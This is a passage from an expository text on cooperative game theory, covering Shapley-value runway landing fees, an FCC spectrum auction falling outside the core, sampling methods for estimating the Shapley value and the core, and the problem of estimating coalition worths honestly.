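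The Skåne municipalities chose to share costs by population. They were planning decades ahead, with a tunnel to a distant lake. They had no reliable forecasts of demand, but population figures were easy to check. But people also began to question the population rule as the tunnel's cost rose, demand grew more slowly than expected, and estimates of local water supplies improved.

### Landing fees

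The cost of a runway depends mainly on the largest aircraft that must use it. Baker in 1965 and Thompson in 1971 proposed dividing the runway into stretches and splitting the cost of each stretch equally among the landings that need it. According to Tijs and Driessen, Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen proved in 1973 that the resulting fees are the Shapley value. Littlechild and Thompson applied game theory to landing fees at Birmingham Airport in 1977.

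Suppose a runway costs 60 if built for a small aircraft, 90 for a medium one and 150 for a large one. All three aircraft need the first stretch, which costs 60. The medium and large aircraft also need the next stretch, which costs 30, and only the large one needs the last stretch, which costs 60.

| Stretch | Cost | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 30 | – | 15 | 15 |
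| Third | 60 | – | – | 60 |
| Fee | 150 | 20 | 35 | 95 |

To see why these fees are Shapley values, imagine the aircraft joining in a random order. The first aircraft that needs a given stretch of runway adds the full cost of that stretch, and later aircraft add nothing to it. Each aircraft that needs the stretch is equally likely to be first, so on average they pay equal shares of its cost. An aircraft's fee is the sum of its shares for all the stretches it needs.

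In general, let tⱼ be the cost of a runway long enough for type j, with the types in order of size, and let nⱼ be the number of landings by type j. If there are m types, the fee for one landing by type j is

t₁/(n₁ + … + nₘ) + (t₂ − t₁)/(n₂ + … + nₘ) + … + (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁)/(nⱼ + … + nₘ).

An aircraft never adds more cost to a larger group than to a smaller group within it, because the larger group already has at least as long a runway. The corresponding savings game is therefore convex, and the fees always pass the stand-alone test.

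Tijs and Driessen offer another rule. If the largest type of aircraft lands at least twice, fees are proportional to the cost of the runway each aircraft needs. This rule can fail the stand-alone test. With five small landings, three medium and two large, its fees are 10.3, 15.5 and 25.9 per landing. The small and medium aircraft pay 98.3 in total, more than the 90 that a runway for them alone would cost. Under the Shapley fees of 6, 12 and 42, they pay only 66.

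The Shapley fees depend on who counts as a player. Suppose three airlines operate the ten landings, each flying a different type of aircraft. If the landings are the players, the airlines pay 30, 36 and 84. If the airlines are the players, the three-aircraft calculation applies and they pay 20, 35 and 95. The airline with small aircraft would prefer to have airlines as the players, although the runway and the traffic are the same either way. The formula also leaves out costs that depend on use, such as wear and congestion.

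### Two winners who paid nothing

In 2016–17 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcast frequencies from television stations and sold them to wireless companies. The companies first bought blocks in each area, then bid for specific positions in the band. In the second phase, each winner paid the loss that its bids caused the other bidders. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which a company acting alone can't gain by misstating its values.

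The areas around De Kalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, had seven blocks of spectrum, A to G. Dish Network had bought one, and T-Mobile and US Cellular had bought three each. T-Mobile won B, C and D with a bid of $3.5 million, US Cellular won E, F and G with a bid of $8.7 million, and Dish got A. T-Mobile and US Cellular had bid $12.2 million in total and paid nothing on those bids, although Dish would have paid $237,000 for G.

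If US Cellular had not bid, T-Mobile's bid for BCD would still have kept Dish in A, because every winner had to receive adjacent blocks. If T-Mobile had not bid, US Cellular's bid for EFG would have done the same. Removing only one company's bids would not have helped Dish, so each company paid zero under the rule. But if neither company had bid, Dish would have won G.

This outcome is outside the core of a game in which the seller is also a player. The government and Dish got nothing from the second phase, but they could both have gained by agreeing on block G. At a price of $100,000, for instance, the government would have gained $100,000 and Dish $137,000. To prevent this, T-Mobile and US Cellular would have had to pay at least $237,000 between them.

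Payments were too low to be in the core in 38 of the 228 second-phase auctions. In three of those 38, some winners paid nothing despite a competing bid. With the same bids, core payments would have raised revenue from $135.9 million to $140.3 million. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) reports that many governments, including those of Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, have used rules that keep payments in the core.

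Those rules remove the protection against misstated values. Suppose T-Mobile and US Cellular had expected to split the $237,000 equally. US Cellular could have bid $50,000 for EFG and nothing for any other position. It would still have won and paid at most $50,000, leaving T-Mobile to pay at least $187,000. If both had tried this, Dish might have won G even though the other two valued their positions far more. Because companies would probably have bid differently under another rule, the extra $4.4 million is not a reliable estimate of what the FCC lost.

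### Too many coalitions to check

The six groups in Skåne required 63 cost estimates, but 20 players would require over a million and 30 players over a billion. Most of these coalitions have never existed, so no accounts record their worths. Sometimes the structure of the problem reduces the data needed. Landing fees depend only on the runway costs and the number of landings by each type of aircraft, and the Shapley value of a truck platoon could be tested from the platoon's makeup alone. Otherwise, the players have to estimate what each coalition would be worth.

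The Shapley value is an average, so it can be estimated by random sampling. One method is to draw joining orders at random and average what each player adds. In Game II, A's contributions in the six orders are 0, 0, 90, 70, 70 and 70, with a standard deviation of 36. The average over 100 random orders will typically be off by about 3.6, and the average over 10,000 by about 0.36. With 20 players, sampling 1,000 orders requires at most 19,001 worths, while the exact calculation requires over a million. The estimated payments always add up to v(N), because the contributions in each order do.

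Sometimes the worths come from a random set of coalitions and not from complete joining orders. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) gives a formula for this case:

1. Start with an equal split of v(N).
2. For each sampled coalition of k players, divide its worth by the number of possible coalitions of size k. Split the result equally among its members as a gain, and equally among the other players as a loss.
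3. If the sample contains m of the M coalitions smaller than the grand coalition, multiply all these gains and losses by M/m.

The estimate always adds up to v(N) and is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is the true Shapley value. But an estimate from a single small sample can be far off. If the sample for Game II is AB and C, the formula gives (85, 85, −50), while the true value is (50, 40, 30).

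Sampling is riskier for the core, because one overlooked coalition can make an unstable division look stable. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) cites proofs that even checking one proposed division is computationally hard in some settings, such as when firms pool their inventories.

A better approach is often to search for the coalitions that would object:

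1. Find a division that satisfies a few coalitions.
2. Search for the coalition with the largest positive excess.
3. If there is one, add its condition and find a new division. If there is none, the division is in the core.

*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* uses this idea to look for the most valuable way to split players into groups that none of their members would leave. With 30 players, the program calculated 766 of about a billion coalition worths and found a solution within 1 percent of the best possible. It could search for an objection without first listing all the worths because a single mathematical model described every coalition. This shortcut isn't available if each worth requires a separate engineering study.

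### What an estimated core guarantees

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that corrects a division a little at a time. When a coalition gets less than it could earn on its own, each member receives an equal share of the shortfall. The method then adjusts everyone's payment so that the total is v(N) again.

In Game II, the process starts from (40, 40, 40), where A and B are together 10 short. Adding 5 to each gives (45, 45, 40), which totals 130, so everyone gives back 3⅓. The new division is (41⅔, 41⅔, 36⅔), and the shortfall is 6⅔. Each further correction for A and B reduces the shortfall by a third. The payments approach (45, 45, 30), which is in the core, but never reach it, so in practice the process ends with a small shortfall.

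Gemp and colleagues prove that repeated corrections of this kind lead towards the core if it isn't empty and the method keeps returning to every coalition. For a version that samples coalitions at random, they prove that the expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of steps. Guaranteeing half the shortfall can therefore take 16 times as many steps. They also bound the largest excess, but only if every coalition's shortfall is small, which a sample can't establish.

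If someone tests a finished division on a new random sample of 3,000 coalitions and finds none that would gain by leaving, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one coalition in a thousand would gain. With 20 players, about 1,000 coalitions could still have a reason to leave. A random sample also gives no special weight to the coalitions most likely to form, such as those between neighbouring towns.

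The method used by Camacho and colleagues can make the opposite error, rejecting divisions that are stable. It finds corners of the core by repeatedly maximizing a randomly weighted sum of the players' payoffs, subject to the conditions for every coalition. The estimated core consists of the corners found so far and all their weighted averages, so every division in it is in the actual core.

Suppose the method has found only two of the three corners of Game II's core, (70, 50, 0) and (70, 20, 30). The estimate then contains only divisions that give A 70, so it excludes the Shapley value, (50, 40, 30), even though that division is stable. Trying more random weights would probably reveal the missing corner. The method still needs the worth of every coalition, so it helps find the shape of the core but doesn't help collect the data.

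### Who estimates the worths?

An exact solution to a game can still lead to bad advice if the worths are wrong. The analyst has to decide what a coalition that has never existed would do, and *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* points out that different assumptions about which resources its members could pool produce different games. These assumptions can determine whether the core is empty. In Skåne, treating several municipalities as a single player also ruled out any coalition that included only some of them.

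*Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985), a collection of studies, includes Norio Okada's account of how Japanese officials divided the cost of the Sameura Dam. The calculation needed so many special assumptions that Young calls the account a "sobering antidote" to theory that takes the data for granted. Another chapter finds that theorists' methods had not yet had much effect on accounting in firms. Accountants need figures that others can verify, partly because they can be legally liable for errors, and the cost of a hypothetical coalition is hard to verify.

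A coalition's members often know its worth best, and they may gain by misstating it. Under the separable-costs method in Skåne, Lund pays 10.90 million. If Lund could persuade the others that supplying itself would cost 12.88 million, not the true 15.88 million, its charge would fall to 9.69 million. An independent engineer might catch the false claim, but would have more trouble checking how much the water is worth to Lund.

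Suppose a computer system costs 90 and is worth 80 to one division of a firm and 40 to another. The firm buys the system if the values the divisions report add up to at least 90, and splits the cost in proportion to those reports. If both tell the truth, they pay 60 and 30. If the second division reports only 10, the firm still buys the system and the second division pays 10. But if the first also reports less than 80, the firm doesn't buy it, and the divisions lose a joint gain of 30.

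Theodore Groves shows in Young's collection that if the divisions use a service jointly and only they know what it is worth to them, no method can always recover exactly the full cost, get the divisions to report that value honestly and provide the best amount of the service at the same time.

The prospects are better when the firm can reserve a specific amount of the service for each division. A bidding procedure then has an equilibrium that provides the efficient amount and covers the cost, and if the core isn't empty, the payments can match the cost exactly. Towns that share a water system could use this procedure, since pipes can deliver a set amount to each town. The procedure would not work for flood control, because a dam protects everyone downstream, including those who claimed they didn't need it.
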